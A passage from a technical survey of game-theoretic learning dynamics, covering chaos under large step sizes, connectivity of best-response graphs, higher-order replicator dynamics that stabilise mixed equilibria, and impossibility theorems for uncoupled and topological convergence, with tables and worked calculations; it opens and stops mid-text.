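To reduce this loss, Hussain and colleagues start at a temperature that guarantees convergence and then lower it only for the player with the highest regret. They repeat this until play no longer settles, and keep the last QRE. In 500 random games with 15 players on a ring, the method reduced regret while keeping play stable. It requires a coordinator who can compare all the players, so independent learners could not use it.

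### Can two players with two strategies be chaotic?

With enough strategies, chaos can occur without large steps. *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (2021) shows that the replicator equation on a matrix game can approximate essentially any smooth dynamical system. With two players and two strategies each, the chaos that Muller and colleagues warn of requires large steps. The next calculation, which is original to this report, checks how large those steps must be.

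In Hawk–Dove with the loss from injury raised from 4 to 8, Hawk earns $1 - 4y$ more than Dove against an opponent who plays Hawk with probability $y$, and the mixed equilibrium is at one quarter. If two identical players use exponential weights, this equilibrium loses its stability at a step size of 2.67. At a step size of 5, their Hawk probability can go from 0.0006 to 0.081, then to 0.72, and back down to 0.0002. Li and Yorke proved that if repeatedly applying a continuous one-dimensional rule can raise a value twice and then lower it to or below its starting point, the rule has cycles of every length and infinitely many starting points that never settle into any cycle. The players' behavior is therefore chaotic in one accepted sense, although most starting points might still lead to a regular cycle.

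So the warning is correct, but only for very large steps. Lanctot and colleagues used steps of 0.01, and Muller and colleagues used 0.001. Whether the warning applies depends on the step size multiplied by the payoffs, so at a step size of 0.01, the payoffs in this example would have to be 500 times larger.

This chaos also requires the players to start with exactly the same probabilities as each other. Otherwise, the gap between their log-odds grows at every step until one always plays Hawk and the other always plays Dove. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) also reports chaos in games of this size and links it to players who switch their moves quickly.

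A floor can turn this chaos into a regular cycle. With PRD, a step size of 4 and a floor of 0.01, two identical players' probability of playing an action can go from 0.03 to 0.13, to 0.35 and then to the floor, so Li and Yorke's condition holds again. But once play reaches the floor, it returns there every seven steps, repeating the same cycle forever.

Chaos caused by large steps can also leave players with more regret than chaos in continuous time. Under the replicator equation, a player's average regret tends to zero even if play is chaotic. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes learners with fixed step sizes whose regret can remain large even though their interests are closely aligned.

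### Most games with a pure equilibrium let simple rules find it

Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) get a much more optimistic result for typical games in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* by representing a game as a graph with one node for each combination of pure strategies. An arrow leads from one node to another if a single player switches to its best response and gains by it. A pure Nash equilibrium is a node with no outgoing arrow. They call a game connected if it has a pure equilibrium and every other node has a path to every pure equilibrium.

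They consider games without ties and give each ranking of outcomes equal weight. If the number of players is large enough compared with the number of strategies, almost all games with a pure equilibrium are connected, and the share of exceptions shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows. The proof shows that, in a typical game of this kind, most nodes have many arrows in and many out, which joins them into one giant group. Paths lead from every node with an outgoing arrow to this group, and from the group to every pure equilibrium. Potential games, by contrast, make up a vanishing share, so the argument that explained convergence in the A/B game almost never applies.

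Their companion paper, *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026), fixes the number of players and lets the number of strategies grow. Among games with a pure equilibrium, the share that are connected then approaches 98.7 percent for three players and 99.998 percent for four, but zero for two. However, if players may switch to any better strategy instead of only the best one, every node has a path to a pure equilibrium in nearly all large two-player games that have one.

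In a connected game, players who follow a simple random rule eventually reach an equilibrium. In each round, every player independently either repeats its last choice or switches to the best response to the others' last choices, each with a fixed positive probability. This works because from any node there is some chance that the players follow a path to an equilibrium one switch at a time, and once there nobody moves. Johnston and colleagues expect the time this takes to grow exponentially with the number of players.

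These results are compatible with widespread chaos, and the way the games are drawn explains only part of the contrast. If payoffs are independent, drawing them at random gives the same distribution of best-response graphs as giving every ranking equal weight. But the connectivity results leave out games without a pure equilibrium, which make up about 37 percent of large games. Pure equilibria can be much rarer in competitive games. A random two-player zero-sum game with 50 strategies per player has a pure equilibrium with probability about $10^{-27}$. Galla and Farmer's games also have two players and many strategies, and connectedness fails in games of this kind.

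The random rule jumps between pure strategies and can by chance leave any cycle that has an exit. Entropy exploration and the replicator equation move a mixed strategy smoothly and deterministically, so they can follow a cycle or a chaotic path indefinitely even if the game has a pure equilibrium. A strict equilibrium still attracts play that starts near it, but random starts in a large game are rarely near one.

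The two lines of research also define success differently. Johnston and colleagues ask whether play eventually stops at some pure equilibrium, while Sanders and colleagues test whether it reaches the same rest point from every starting point. A coordination game with two strict equilibria therefore fails the second test even if every run converges.

### No survey of PRD

None of the surveys described here tested PRD. Galla and Farmer, Sanders and colleagues, and Chan and colleagues all used entropy exploration, and the connectivity results concern rules that choose pure strategies. Li and colleagues ran PRD on thousands of random constant-sum games, but they used it as a solver inside PSRO. They measured exploitability after each round of training, not whether play under PRD settled, cycled or became chaotic.

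PRD cannot have a general convergence guarantee like the one for entropy exploration. In Matching Pennies, for every $\gamma$ below 1, continuous-time PRD that starts close enough to the equilibrium circles it without ever reaching the floor on action probabilities. PRD therefore converges from every start in every game only when it is forced to play uniformly.

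## Mixed equilibria that learning cannot hold

PRD circles the equilibrium of Matching Pennies because, under the replicator equation, an equilibrium in which all players use all their strategies cannot attract nearby play. This is true in every game with separate players. Learning rules that store more than the current strategy can stabilize some of these equilibria, but a rule that works for one may fail for another.

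### A volume that cannot shrink

Take a player with $n$ strategies and compare each probability with the last one:

$$\ell_i = \log\frac{x_i}{x_n}, \qquad \dot\ell_i = u_i - u_n.$$

As in the recurrence proof for zero-sum games, the right side does not depend on the player's own strategy. Liouville's formula gives the rate at which the motion expands or shrinks a small region of starting points by adding up how strongly each coordinate's rate of change depends on that same coordinate. Here every term is zero, so the region keeps its volume, measured in these log ratios. A fully mixed equilibrium therefore cannot attract all nearby play, because a small ball of starting points around it would then shrink towards a single point and its volume would fall to zero.

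The argument needs no assumption about payoffs or the number of players. *Higher Order Game Dynamics* (Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2012) credits it to Ritzberger and Weibull. *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (2022) adds that a fully mixed equilibrium cannot repel play in every direction either. The eigenvalues at a fully mixed equilibrium add up to zero, so either one of them has a positive real part and play moves away, or all the real parts are zero. The A/B coordination game is an example of the first case. Its eigenvalues at the mixed equilibrium are 2/3 and −2/3, so play approaches along one line and leaves along another. Matching Pennies is an example of the second, with eigenvalues $\pm i$.

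Learning cannot hold partly mixed equilibria either. Without the unused strategies, play follows the replicator equation of a smaller game in which the equilibrium is fully mixed, so the same argument applies. The argument does not rule out pure equilibria, because the log ratios go to infinity there and a region can approach the equilibrium without losing volume.

The result carries over to continuous-time PRD whenever every equilibrium probability is above the floor, because the floor is then inactive nearby.

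Play can converge to a mixed equilibrium in a single population, because a strategy's own share affects the payoffs of everyone in it. In one-population Hawk–Dove, the eigenvalue at the half-and-half mixture is −0.5, so play converges to it. *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games* gives the general theorem that a mixture attracts nearby play if it resists small groups of deviants, in the sense that Taylor and Jonker started from. *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (2019) covers networks of two-player games in which members of a population also play each other. In these networks, volume stays constant if the games within each population are zero-sum.

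### Giving recent payoffs extra weight

Higher-order replicator dynamics add variables that store something about past payoffs. One large class changes only the score behind exponential weights:

$$z_i(t) = \int_0^t \big[1 + w(\tau)\big]\,u_i(t-\tau)\,d\tau, \qquad x_i \propto e^{z_i}.$$

A payoff from $\tau$ units of time ago has weight $1 + w(\tau)$, and $w = 0$ gives the replicator equation. The part that $w$ adds is a filter in the engineering sense, meaning that it turns one signal into another.

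With $w(\tau) = \gamma\lambda e^{-\lambda\tau}$ (where $\gamma$ is not PRD's exploration rate), this becomes the anticipatory replicator dynamics of Arslan and Shamma. Equivalently, the player keeps a moving average $v$ of each payoff $u$, with $\dot v = \lambda(u - v)$, and responds to $u + \gamma\lambda(u - v)$ instead of $u$. The dynamics are called anticipatory because $\lambda(u - v)$ estimates how fast the payoff is changing, so the player in effect responds to a forecast.

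The moving average gives old values less and less weight, so volume in the larger space of scores and averages can shrink. Extra variables that don't discount the past in this way do not help. Laraki and Mertikopoulos studied players who accumulate payoffs twice or more, so that payoffs set the acceleration of a score instead of its speed. These players reach strict equilibria faster, but Laraki and Mertikopoulos prove that only pure profiles can attract nearby play.

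*Convergence of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics in Contractive Games* (Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma, 2026) identifies filters that lead to convergence across a class of one-population games called contractive games. These are the stable games from the comparison with the projection dynamic, in which, broadly, strategies lose relative payoff as they become more common. If the equilibrium is isolated and fully mixed and the filter is strictly passive, play that starts near the equilibrium converges to it. Strictly passive means that when payoffs oscillate at any steady frequency, the filter's output is less than a quarter of a cycle out of step with them. The proof tracks an energy-like quantity that a contractive game cannot increase and that the filter reduces.

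One example is ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors with $w(\tau) = e^{-\tau} + e^{-2\tau}$. Each new payoff starts with a weight of three, which fades to one over time, and play converges to the equilibrium instead of circling it.

Convergence from every interior start is harder to prove. Abdelraouf and colleagues prove it for strictly contractive games with a symmetric payoff table, such as a traffic network in which each driver's route slows the others down. Their result does not cover Rock-Paper-Scissors, whose payoff table is not symmetric.

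Putting extra weight on the wrong payoffs can destabilize an equilibrium. A second paper by Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma, *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics* (2026), proves that for any filter in their class that is not passive, some strictly contractive game has an equilibrium that the rule moves away from. Their example uses $w(\tau) = e^{-\tau} - e^{-2\tau}$, which gives a new payoff zero weight and peaks 0.7 units of time later. The game is a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors with payoffs of about 2.74 for a win, −2.59 for a loss and −0.15 for a tie. The plain replicator equation converges in this game, but the rule with the delayed response does not.

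### Spirals can be reversed, straight lines cannot

Outside contractive games, the eigenvalues of the replicator equation determine what a filter can do. Let $\mu$ be one of them at a fully mixed equilibrium. Under the filtered rule, small deviations change like $e^{st}$, where $s$ solves

$$1 = \mu\Big(\frac1s + g(s)\Big), \qquad g(s) = \int_0^\infty w(\tau)e^{-s\tau}\,d\tau.$$

If $\mu$ is real and positive, no filter in the class makes the equilibrium attract nearby play. Abdelraouf and colleagues prove this by considering positive real $s$. The bracket is arbitrarily large near $s = 0$ and tends to zero as $s$ grows, so it equals $1/\mu$ at some positive $s$, and that value is a positive growth rate.

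The theorem assumes a single population, payoffs that vary smoothly with the shares, an isolated fully mixed equilibrium, the same filter for every strategy, and a $w$ that decays exponentially. It does not cover filters whose internal variables can grow without limit.

The simplest case is a one-population game with two strategies and a payoff of 1 for matching and 0 otherwise. If $x$ is the share of the first strategy, then

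$$\dot x = x(1-x)(2x-1),$$

and the slope at the mixed equilibrium $x = \tfrac12$ is 0.5. This is the only eigenvalue, so the theorem applies. With $w(\tau) = e^{-\tau}$, the equation for $s$ reduces to $s^2 = \tfrac12$, and deviations grow at rate 0.71, faster than without the filter. With $w(\tau) = -9e^{-\tau}$, so that recent success counts against a strategy, growth slows to 0.10 but does not stop.

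The next table gives original calculations for four one-population games. The middle columns show the growth rate of the deviation that shrinks slowest or grows fastest. Play converges when this rate is negative.

| Game | Replicator equation | With $w(\tau) = e^{-\tau}$ | Entropy exploration holds the equilibrium at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk–Dove | −0.50 | −0.29 | any temperature |
| Rock-Paper-Scissors | 0 | −0.50 | any positive temperature |
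| Bad Rock-Paper-Scissors (win 2, loss 3) | 0.17 | −0.16 | temperatures above 0.17 |
| Matching game | 0.50 | 0.71 | temperatures above 0.50 |

Bad Rock-Paper-Scissors is not contractive, yet the filter stabilises its equilibrium. Without the filter, play spirals away from the equilibrium. Responding more strongly to recent payoffs changes the timing of the response enough to turn the spiral inward. In the matching game, play moves away from the equilibrium in a straight line. Once a population has drifted towards one strategy, payoffs keep favouring that strategy, so no reweighting of past payoffs can favour a return to the equilibrium.

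### A tailor-made rule for each equilibrium

Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, allow a wider class of rules and get a much more general positive result. They study games with any finite number of separate players. Each player's rule is uncoupled, meaning it uses the payoffs of the player's own strategies but not the other players' preferences.

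Each player adds a correction to its payoffs before applying the replicator equation. A washout filter subtracts a moving average from the payoffs, leaving only their changes, and a linear system with its own internal variables turns this signal into the correction. When payoffs stop changing, the correction can vanish, so Nash equilibria remain rest points.

Toonsi and Shamma prove that every isolated, fully mixed equilibrium that meets a regularity condition can be made to attract nearby play by some choice of these linear systems. The condition is that any small joint change of strategies changes some player's payoff differences to first order. Almost all games satisfy a closely related condition. The same rules still work after small changes to the payoff table.

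The theorem guarantees that suitable systems exist for each equilibrium, but the players may not be able to find them. Each player's rule uses only its own payoffs, yet the right coefficients depend on the whole game, and no single choice works for every game. Toonsi and Shamma construct two four-player games with identical payoff tables. In one, the players form a ring in which each player's payoff depends on the next player, and in the other they form two separate pairs. No uncoupled higher-order rule that meets mild smoothness and uniqueness conditions can make the fully mixed equilibrium exponentially stable in both games. The matrices that govern small deviations in the two games differ by an odd number of column swaps, so their determinants have opposite signs, but stability in both games would require the same sign.

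The rules can also behave absurdly outside the game they were built for. In the two-player matching game, Toonsi and Shamma hold play at the half-and-half equilibrium by giving the players different rules, one of which has an internal variable that grows on its own. In the linearised equations, the slowest deviations decay at a rate of about 0.05, halving about every 13 units of time. But if the player with the growing variable faces constant payoffs of 1 for the first strategy and 0 for the second, the variable grows without limit and the player ends up always choosing the second strategy.

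To exclude such rules, Toonsi and Shamma propose an "asymptotic best response" property, which requires a player's expected payoff to approach the best available if payoffs settle down. Rules with stable internal variables have this property because the replicator equation does. But Toonsi and Shamma prove that no rule of their form with stable internal variables can hold the mixed equilibrium in the matching game. This two-player result matches the one-population theorem, and the cause in both is a positive real eigenvalue.

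A well-behaved rule can sometimes hold a mixed equilibrium even when the players' interests are aligned. Toonsi and Shamma give a coordination game with three strategies per player and seven equilibria. They use target gradient play, in which a player moves towards the mixed strategy nearest to the sum of its current strategy and its payoffs. The eigenvalues at the fully mixed equilibrium are $\pm 1.17 \pm 0.20i$, so play spirals away from it. An anticipatory version of the rule can bring play back, but only from a small region around the equilibrium.

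### Learning from payoffs alone, with a floor

Toonsi and Shamma also study players who see only the payoff of the strategy they just played. The basic algorithm is Cross learning with shrinking steps and a floor $\varepsilon$. In round $t$, a player with stored strategy $x$ draws a strategy $a$ from $\sigma$, the nearest mixed strategy to $x$ that respects the floor. After receiving a payoff $r$, which must be positive, the player moves $x$ a fraction $\delta r/(t+1)$ of the way towards playing $a$ for certain. PRD uses the same nearest-point projection to replace the stored strategy, whereas here it affects only what the player does, so the stored probabilities can fall below the floor.

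The average motion of the stored strategy is

$$\dot x_k = \sigma_k u_k - \bar u\,x_k,$$

with all payoffs computed from the strategies actually played. If no probability is below the floor, then $\sigma = x$ and this is exactly the replicator equation. Near a fully mixed equilibrium with a small enough floor, the basic algorithm therefore inherits the replicator equation's failure to converge.

The full algorithm adds the corrections from the previous theorem. A player divides each payoff by the probability of the strategy played, as in exponential weights with limited feedback, and feeds the resulting estimate to the washout filter. The floor keeps these estimates bounded and ensures that play has a chance of coming close to the equilibrium from any point. If an internal variable is unstable, the algorithm also needs damping and added noise to keep that variable bounded.

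Toonsi and Shamma prove that, for small enough $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the strategies converge to the chosen equilibrium with positive probability. The theorem gives no lower bound on that probability and no rate of convergence. It also requires a fully mixed equilibrium, so it does not cover equilibria in which some pure strategy has probability zero.

In those games the floor distorts the basic algorithm just as it distorts PRD, even though the algorithm does not project its stored strategy. (The derivation that follows is original.) Setting the average motion to zero gives a stored probability of $\varepsilon u_k/\bar u$ for a strategy played at the floor. The projection raises this to $\varepsilon$ by subtracting a common amount from the strategies above the floor. PRD's rest condition follows, so the strategies played at rest are exactly PRD's rest points, including the distorted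 one in the game with the useless third row.

### Giving up exact Nash rest points

All the filters so far keep fully mixed Nash equilibria as rest points. Abdelraouf and colleagues show what becomes possible without this requirement. They let scores decay:

$$\dot z_i = -a z_i + k u_i, \qquad x_i \propto e^{z_i}.$$

This is entropy exploration with temperature $T = a/k$, and its rest points are quantal response equilibria (QREs). For any one-population game with smoothly varying payoffs, some temperature gives a QRE that attracts nearby play. The proof uses a $T$ above a bound on how strongly a change in the shares can reinforce itself through payoffs. In the matching game that bound is 0.5, which is also the exact threshold.

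Abdelraouf and colleagues prove that a fully mixed Nash equilibrium is a rest point of this rule only if it gives every strategy the same probability, as the half-and-half mixture does. In other games, a temperature high enough for the proof may give a poor approximation to a Nash equilibrium.

The stable QRE may also not correspond to the mixed equilibrium. In the one-population version of the A/B game, the rest point that does correspond to it separates the two outcomes and stays unstable until the temperature is high enough to remove it.

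### Which mixed equilibria survive, and who benefits

So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, ask which mixed equilibria players can approach without tailor-made rules. In each round, every player moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards a smoothed best response, the strategy that maximises expected payoff minus a penalty. The penalty is a strength $\beta$ times any smooth, strictly convex function that keeps every probability positive. If that function is negative entropy, the rest points are QREs at temperature $\beta$.

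Different penalties make players respond to the same payoffs at different speeds and in different directions. An equilibrium is uniformly stable in So and Ma's sense if, for every combination of such responses, all the eigenvalues of the players' joint response to small deviations are purely imaginary. The eigenvalues again add up to zero, so if any of them is not purely imaginary, at least one has a positive real part.

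With two players and two strategies each, the test depends on only two numbers. Let $c_1$ be the rate at which the row player's advantage from its first strategy rises with the column player's probability of playing its own first strategy, and let $c_2$ be the same rate with the players swapped. The eigenvalues are positive multiples of $\pm\sqrt{c_1c_2}$. The equilibrium is uniformly stable in Matching Pennies, where the numbers are 4 and −4 and the eigenvalues are imaginary, but not in the A/B game, where both numbers are 3 and the eigenvalues are real.

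So and Ma prove that if an equilibrium fails the test, then for some choice of penalties, play moves away from the nearby smoothed equilibrium once $\beta$ is small, whatever the value of $\eta$. They also prove that if the game has a unique Nash equilibrium and the test holds throughout a region around it, then for every choice of penalties, play that starts close enough converges to the smoothed equilibrium when $\eta$ is small enough. The difference between passing the test at the equilibrium and passing it throughout a region matters only with three or more players, because with two players the joint response to payoffs is the same at every point.

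Approximating Nash play more accurately takes more rounds. In Matching Pennies with an entropy penalty, the step-size limit found earlier requires $\eta$ to stay below about 0.02 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.0002 at $\beta = 0.01$. In general, So and Ma's bound on the distance from Nash play after $t$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$.

The result also holds for partly mixed equilibria in which every unused strategy earns strictly less than the ones in use. Only the game without the unused strategies has to pass the test. The game with the useless third row passes because, without C, the two numbers are 2 and −4. Entropy smoothing can therefore approach this game's Nash equilibrium as closely as desired, whereas PRD with a fixed floor moves the rest point and drives play away from it.

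Uniform stability also limits how much players can gain by moving together. So and Ma prove that if the test holds throughout a region around a fully mixed equilibrium, no small joint change of strategies can make every player strictly better off. This result counts only the part of each payoff that the player's own choice affects. In the matching game, by contrast, both players gain if both shift towards the same strategy, and this shared gain pulls play away from the equilibrium. Strict equilibria have no such guarantee. For example, learning can settle on mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma or on hare in the Stag Hunt.

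The proviso matters. Suppose each player in Matching Pennies also earns 3 whenever the opponent shows Heads. Neither player can influence its own bonus, so learning proceeds exactly as before, and the half-and-half equilibrium still passes the test. Each player earns 1.5 on average at that equilibrium, but if both always showed Heads, one would earn 4 and the other 2, both more than 1.5.

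## Limits on every learning rule: impossibility and computational difficulty

The volume argument applies only to the replicator equation and closely related dynamics, so it does not rule out another learning rule that reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. More general theorems apply to learning rules of almost any form.

### Players who ignore one another's payoffs

A rule is uncoupled if each player adjusts using its own payoff table and everyone's current strategies, but not the other players' payoff tables. The replicator equation, PRD and entropy exploration are all uncoupled. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no uncoupled rule of a broad kind converges to equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. The result covers deterministic, continuous-time rules in which the players' rates of change depend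 only on the current mixed strategies and vary smoothly with them. It also requires the equilibrium to attract nearby play exponentially fast. Without the restriction on information, convergence is trivial because players who know the equilibrium $x^*$ can follow $\dot x = x^* - x$.

The proof uses a game introduced by James Jordan. Each of three players has two strategies. Player 1 earns 1 for differing from player 2, player 2 for differing from player 3, and player 3 for differing from player 1. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses each strategy with probability 1/2.

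If player 3's payoffs change slightly, so that it earns a little more from one kind of mismatch than from the other, then it is indifferent only if player 1 plays its first strategy with a slightly different probability $p$. The equilibrium moves to $(p, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, and a convergent rule must leave player 1 at rest there in the changed game. Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so if the rule is also uncoupled, it must leave player 1 at rest at that point in the original game too.

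This holds for every $p$ near one half, so player 1's rate of change does not depend on its own probability along this line. The same is true of the other two players. The matrix that governs small deviations therefore has zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to zero and cannot all have negative real parts. The zero sum follows here from what the players know, rather than from a specific formula as it did for the replicator equation.

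In Jordan's game the replicator equation is

$$\dot x_i = x_i(1-x_i)(1-2x_{i+1}),$$

with player 1 following player 3, and its eigenvalues at the equilibrium are −0.5 and $0.25 \pm 0.43i$. Play that starts nearby spirals away unless the three probabilities are equal. Continuous-time PRD does the same for any $\gamma$ below 1, because the floor is inactive near the equilibrium.

The theorem does not contradict the exact convergence of some uncoupled rules in zero-sum games, because players who know that their game is zero-sum can infer the opponent's payoffs from their own. It also does not cover rules with internal variables, such as those of Toonsi and Shamma, because the state of these rules includes more than the current strategies.

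Some uncoupled rules make the long-run frequencies of joint play approach the set of correlated equilibria in every game. In a correlated equilibrium, which is a weaker concept than Nash equilibrium, a random device recommends a strategy to each player, and no player can gain by disobeying after seeing its own recommendation. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, half in jest, that coordination has to appear somewhere, either in the equilibrium or in the rule that leads to it.

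### What random search can do

Random moves offer another way out, because players can keep trying combinations until they hit an equilibrium. The difficulty is that no player can recognise an equilibrium alone. In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006), the players see one another's choices but only their own payoffs. The paper first shows that random moves are not enough if players remember only the last round. One of its examples is this game:

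| | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| **E** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **F** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **G** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The only pure equilibrium is (G, G), and in every cell at least one player is already playing a best response. That player must stay put because, as far as it can tell, the opponent's payoffs could make the current cell the only pure equilibrium, where a convergent rule would have to keep it. If neither player is at G, at most one can move there. Once one player is at G, the other is already playing a best response, so it cannot move to G.

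With one more round of memory, players can reach a pure equilibrium with probability one in every game that has one. Each player repeats its last choice if all players made the same choices in the last two rounds and its own choice is a best response. Otherwise it picks a strategy uniformly at random. A repeated round is a shared signal to check for equilibrium, and play stops changing only if every player's check succeeds.

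The search can be very slow. If two players have 50 strategies each and the game has a single pure equilibrium, they must play that one combination out of 2,500 twice in a row by chance, which takes about six million rounds on average.

For mixed equilibria, a similar search over longer blocks of rounds makes the long-run frequencies of play approach an approximate equilibrium. Remembering any fixed number of recent rounds is not enough to make the mixed strategies themselves settle, but a finite memory that the player can update freely is enough.

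Hart and Mas-Colell conclude that exhaustive experimentation is key to reaching equilibrium. Even a ban on playing the currently worst strategy can prevent it. In Jordan's game, each player has two strategies, so the ban forces everyone to play best responses, and play never reaches the equilibrium. PRD's floor keeps every strategy in use, but its update is deterministic, so PRD does not experiment in this sense.

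Johnston and colleagues cite Yakov Babichenko's proof that when players see only their own payoffs, no learning rule settles permanently at a pure equilibrium in every game that has one, even if ties are excluded. Under Peyton Young's trial-and-error learning, such players spend all but an arbitrarily small share of the time at a pure equilibrium, but they must keep experimenting forever.

The games in which learning rules with one-round memory fail are unusual. The proof requires a cycle of strategy combinations, at each of which exactly one player wants to switch strategy. Such cycles become exponentially rare as the number of players grows, which is consistent with the finding that simple random rules succeed in most large games with a pure equilibrium.

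### A game whose equilibria form a loop

Hart and Mas-Colell's first theorem depends on players not knowing one another's payoffs. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, drop that restriction, so that even a central planner who knows the whole payoff table could choose the rule. Their game comes from Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens:

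| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Middle** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Top is always a best response for the row player. Middle ties with it only if the column player never plays Left, and Bottom ties with it only if the column player never plays Right. The game is symmetric, so Left is always a best response for the column player, Centre ties with it only if the row player never plays Top, and Right ties with it only if the row player never plays Bottom.

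Working through the cases gives six pure equilibria, joined in a ring:

(Top, Left) – (Top, Right) – (Middle, Right) – (Middle, Centre) – (Bottom, Centre) – (Bottom, Left) – back to (Top, Left).

Neighbouring equilibria on this ring differ in one player's strategy, and every mixture of that player's two strategies also gives an equilibrium. The game has no other equilibria, so the full set is a closed loop with six straight sides inside the four-dimensional set of strategy profiles.

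Milionis and colleagues define convergence using a Lyapunov function, a score that measures progress. The score must vary continuously, fall over time from every profile that is not an equilibrium, and be the same at all connected equilibria. Every equilibrium must also be a rest point. They prove that no deterministic, continuous rule meets these conditions in this game, in continuous or discrete time.

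The contradiction comes from the shape of the loop:

1. Suppose such a rule exists. The score is then lowest on the loop, and all play approaches it. The profiles with a score just above the minimum form a thin tube around the loop, which play can enter but not leave.
2. The set of all strategy profiles has no holes, so a flexible sheet can span the loop, like a soap film on a wire ring.
3. Let every point of the sheet move according to the rule. After some finite time, the whole sheet lies inside the tube.
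4. The edge of the sheet has not moved, because it consists of equilibria, and these are rest points. The sheet therefore still spans the loop, now without leaving the tube.
5. A thin tube around a loop has a hole through the middle, so no sheet inside it can span the loop.

Milionis and colleagues express the same mismatch with the Conley index, which algebraically describes the holes in a region around an attractor. An attractor is a set that play approaches from every point in some surrounding region. Its index must be the same for every such region, but here the thin tube has one hole and the full set of profiles has none.

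### What the theorem leaves possible

Each player's strategies can still converge to a Nash equilibrium in this game, and under the replicator equation they do. (This calculation is original.) With $x$ for the row player and $y$ for the column player,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{x_{\text{Middle}}}{x_{\text{Top}}} = -2y_{\text{Left}}, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{x_{\text{Bottom}}}{x_{\text{Top}}} = -y_{\text{Right}}.$$

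Neither ratio ever rises, so both approach a limit, and so do the column player's corresponding ratios. The strategies therefore converge from every starting point where all probabilities are positive, and the limit must be a Nash equilibrium.

All these limits lie on the two sides of the loop that meet at (Top, Left). If play starts very close to (Middle, Centre), which is also an equilibrium, it moves away and crosses to another part of the loop. A score that falls along that path cannot be the same at both ends.

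Such equilibria are fragile because small disturbances can push play along the loop, from one rest point to the next, until it is back near (Middle, Centre) and leaves again. A profile is chain recurrent if play can return to it by following the rule with occasional jumps, however small the permitted jumps are. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, uses this definition to state the theorem that, under every rule, the chain recurrent profiles of this game differ from its Nash equilibria.

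The theorem does not cover random rules. Extending it to players with memory requires extra assumptions, and Milionis and colleagues leave the optimistic rules used in zero-sum games to future work.

### Approximate equilibria, and a check on PRD

A weaker goal is to reach an approximate equilibrium, where no player's regret exceeds a fixed tolerance. Milionis and colleagues extend their theorem to this case, with the same kind of score and with every approximate equilibrium as a rest point. For small tolerances, the approximate equilibria form a thickened loop with a hole. With payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, their computations show that the hole remains up to a tolerance of at least 0.09 (0.27 in the table above) and has filled in by 0.12.

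This version also holds for all games whose payoffs are close enough to those in the table. Changing the payoffs slightly may leave only a few isolated exact equilibria, but the approximate ones still surround the old loop. The exceptions therefore have positive measure, so payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution covering this range would produce one with positive probability. This version requires many more rest points than the exact one, so it is not simply a stronger result.

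PRD cannot reach any exact equilibrium of the loop game, because each one gives some strategy zero probability and PRD's floor keeps every probability positive. Only the approximate theorem could therefore apply. PRD is deterministic, and it is continuous because moving points to the nearest permitted strategy never increases the distance between them. But PRD fails the theorem's requirement that a rule stay still at every approximate equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, for example, if the row player shows Heads with probability 0.51 and the column player mixes evenly, the resulting regret is only 0.02, yet play keeps moving.

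The 2022 version shows, without requiring rest points, that the set of chain recurrent profiles cannot be exactly the set of approximate equilibria. This result also allows PRD to end up in a small part of the set of approximate equilibria, which would be good enough in practice.

A direct calculation says more about how PRD behaves in this game. (It is original.) With a floor of 0.01, Top is strictly better than Bottom because the column player always plays Right sometimes. The floor-constrained game therefore has one equilibrium, in which both players put 0.98 on Top and Left. PRD can also stop at (Bottom, Left):

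| | Near (Top, Left) | Near (Bottom, Left) |
|---|---|---|
| Row player's payoff | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Column player's payoff | 0.95 | −0.98 |
| NashConv | 0.039 | 0.039 |

At the second point, Top's probability would grow at a rate of 0.0003. Keeping Middle at its floor requires an adjustment of 0.0193, and an equal split would take about 0.0097 from Top, so Top stays at its minimum. Both points attract nearby play. If the column player is near Left and the row player has Middle at its floor, PRD moves towards Bottom whenever Bottom's probability exceeds about 0.61. Clipping and renormalising would let Top's probability slowly rise relative to Bottom's. PRD comes close to a Nash equilibrium at both points, but the projection can keep it near one where the column player loses almost 2.

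The theorem about uncoupled rules is the more informative of the two for PRD. Its conclusion applies directly in Jordan's game, and accepting an approximate equilibrium does not help, because with a probability floor of 0.01, one player could gain about 0.97 by switching strategies as play passes near a corner.

### Rules that converge but are hard to compute

In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) reconsider what the topological theorem shows, pointing out that it depends on an unusual game and a demanding definition of convergence. Two of the three also worked on the original theorem.

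A two-player game is nondegenerate if no mixed strategy that uses $k$ strategies has more than $k$ pure best responses. The loop game is degenerate because Top and Bottom are both best responses to pure Left. Almost all games are nondegenerate and have an odd number of separate equilibria, so they have no loop of equilibria to obstruct convergence.

Their paper also separates three definitions of convergence:

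| What the rule must do | Can some rule do it in every game? |
|---|---|
| Reach some Nash equilibrium from every start | Yes |
| Also have a score that falls wherever play is not at an equilibrium | Yes |
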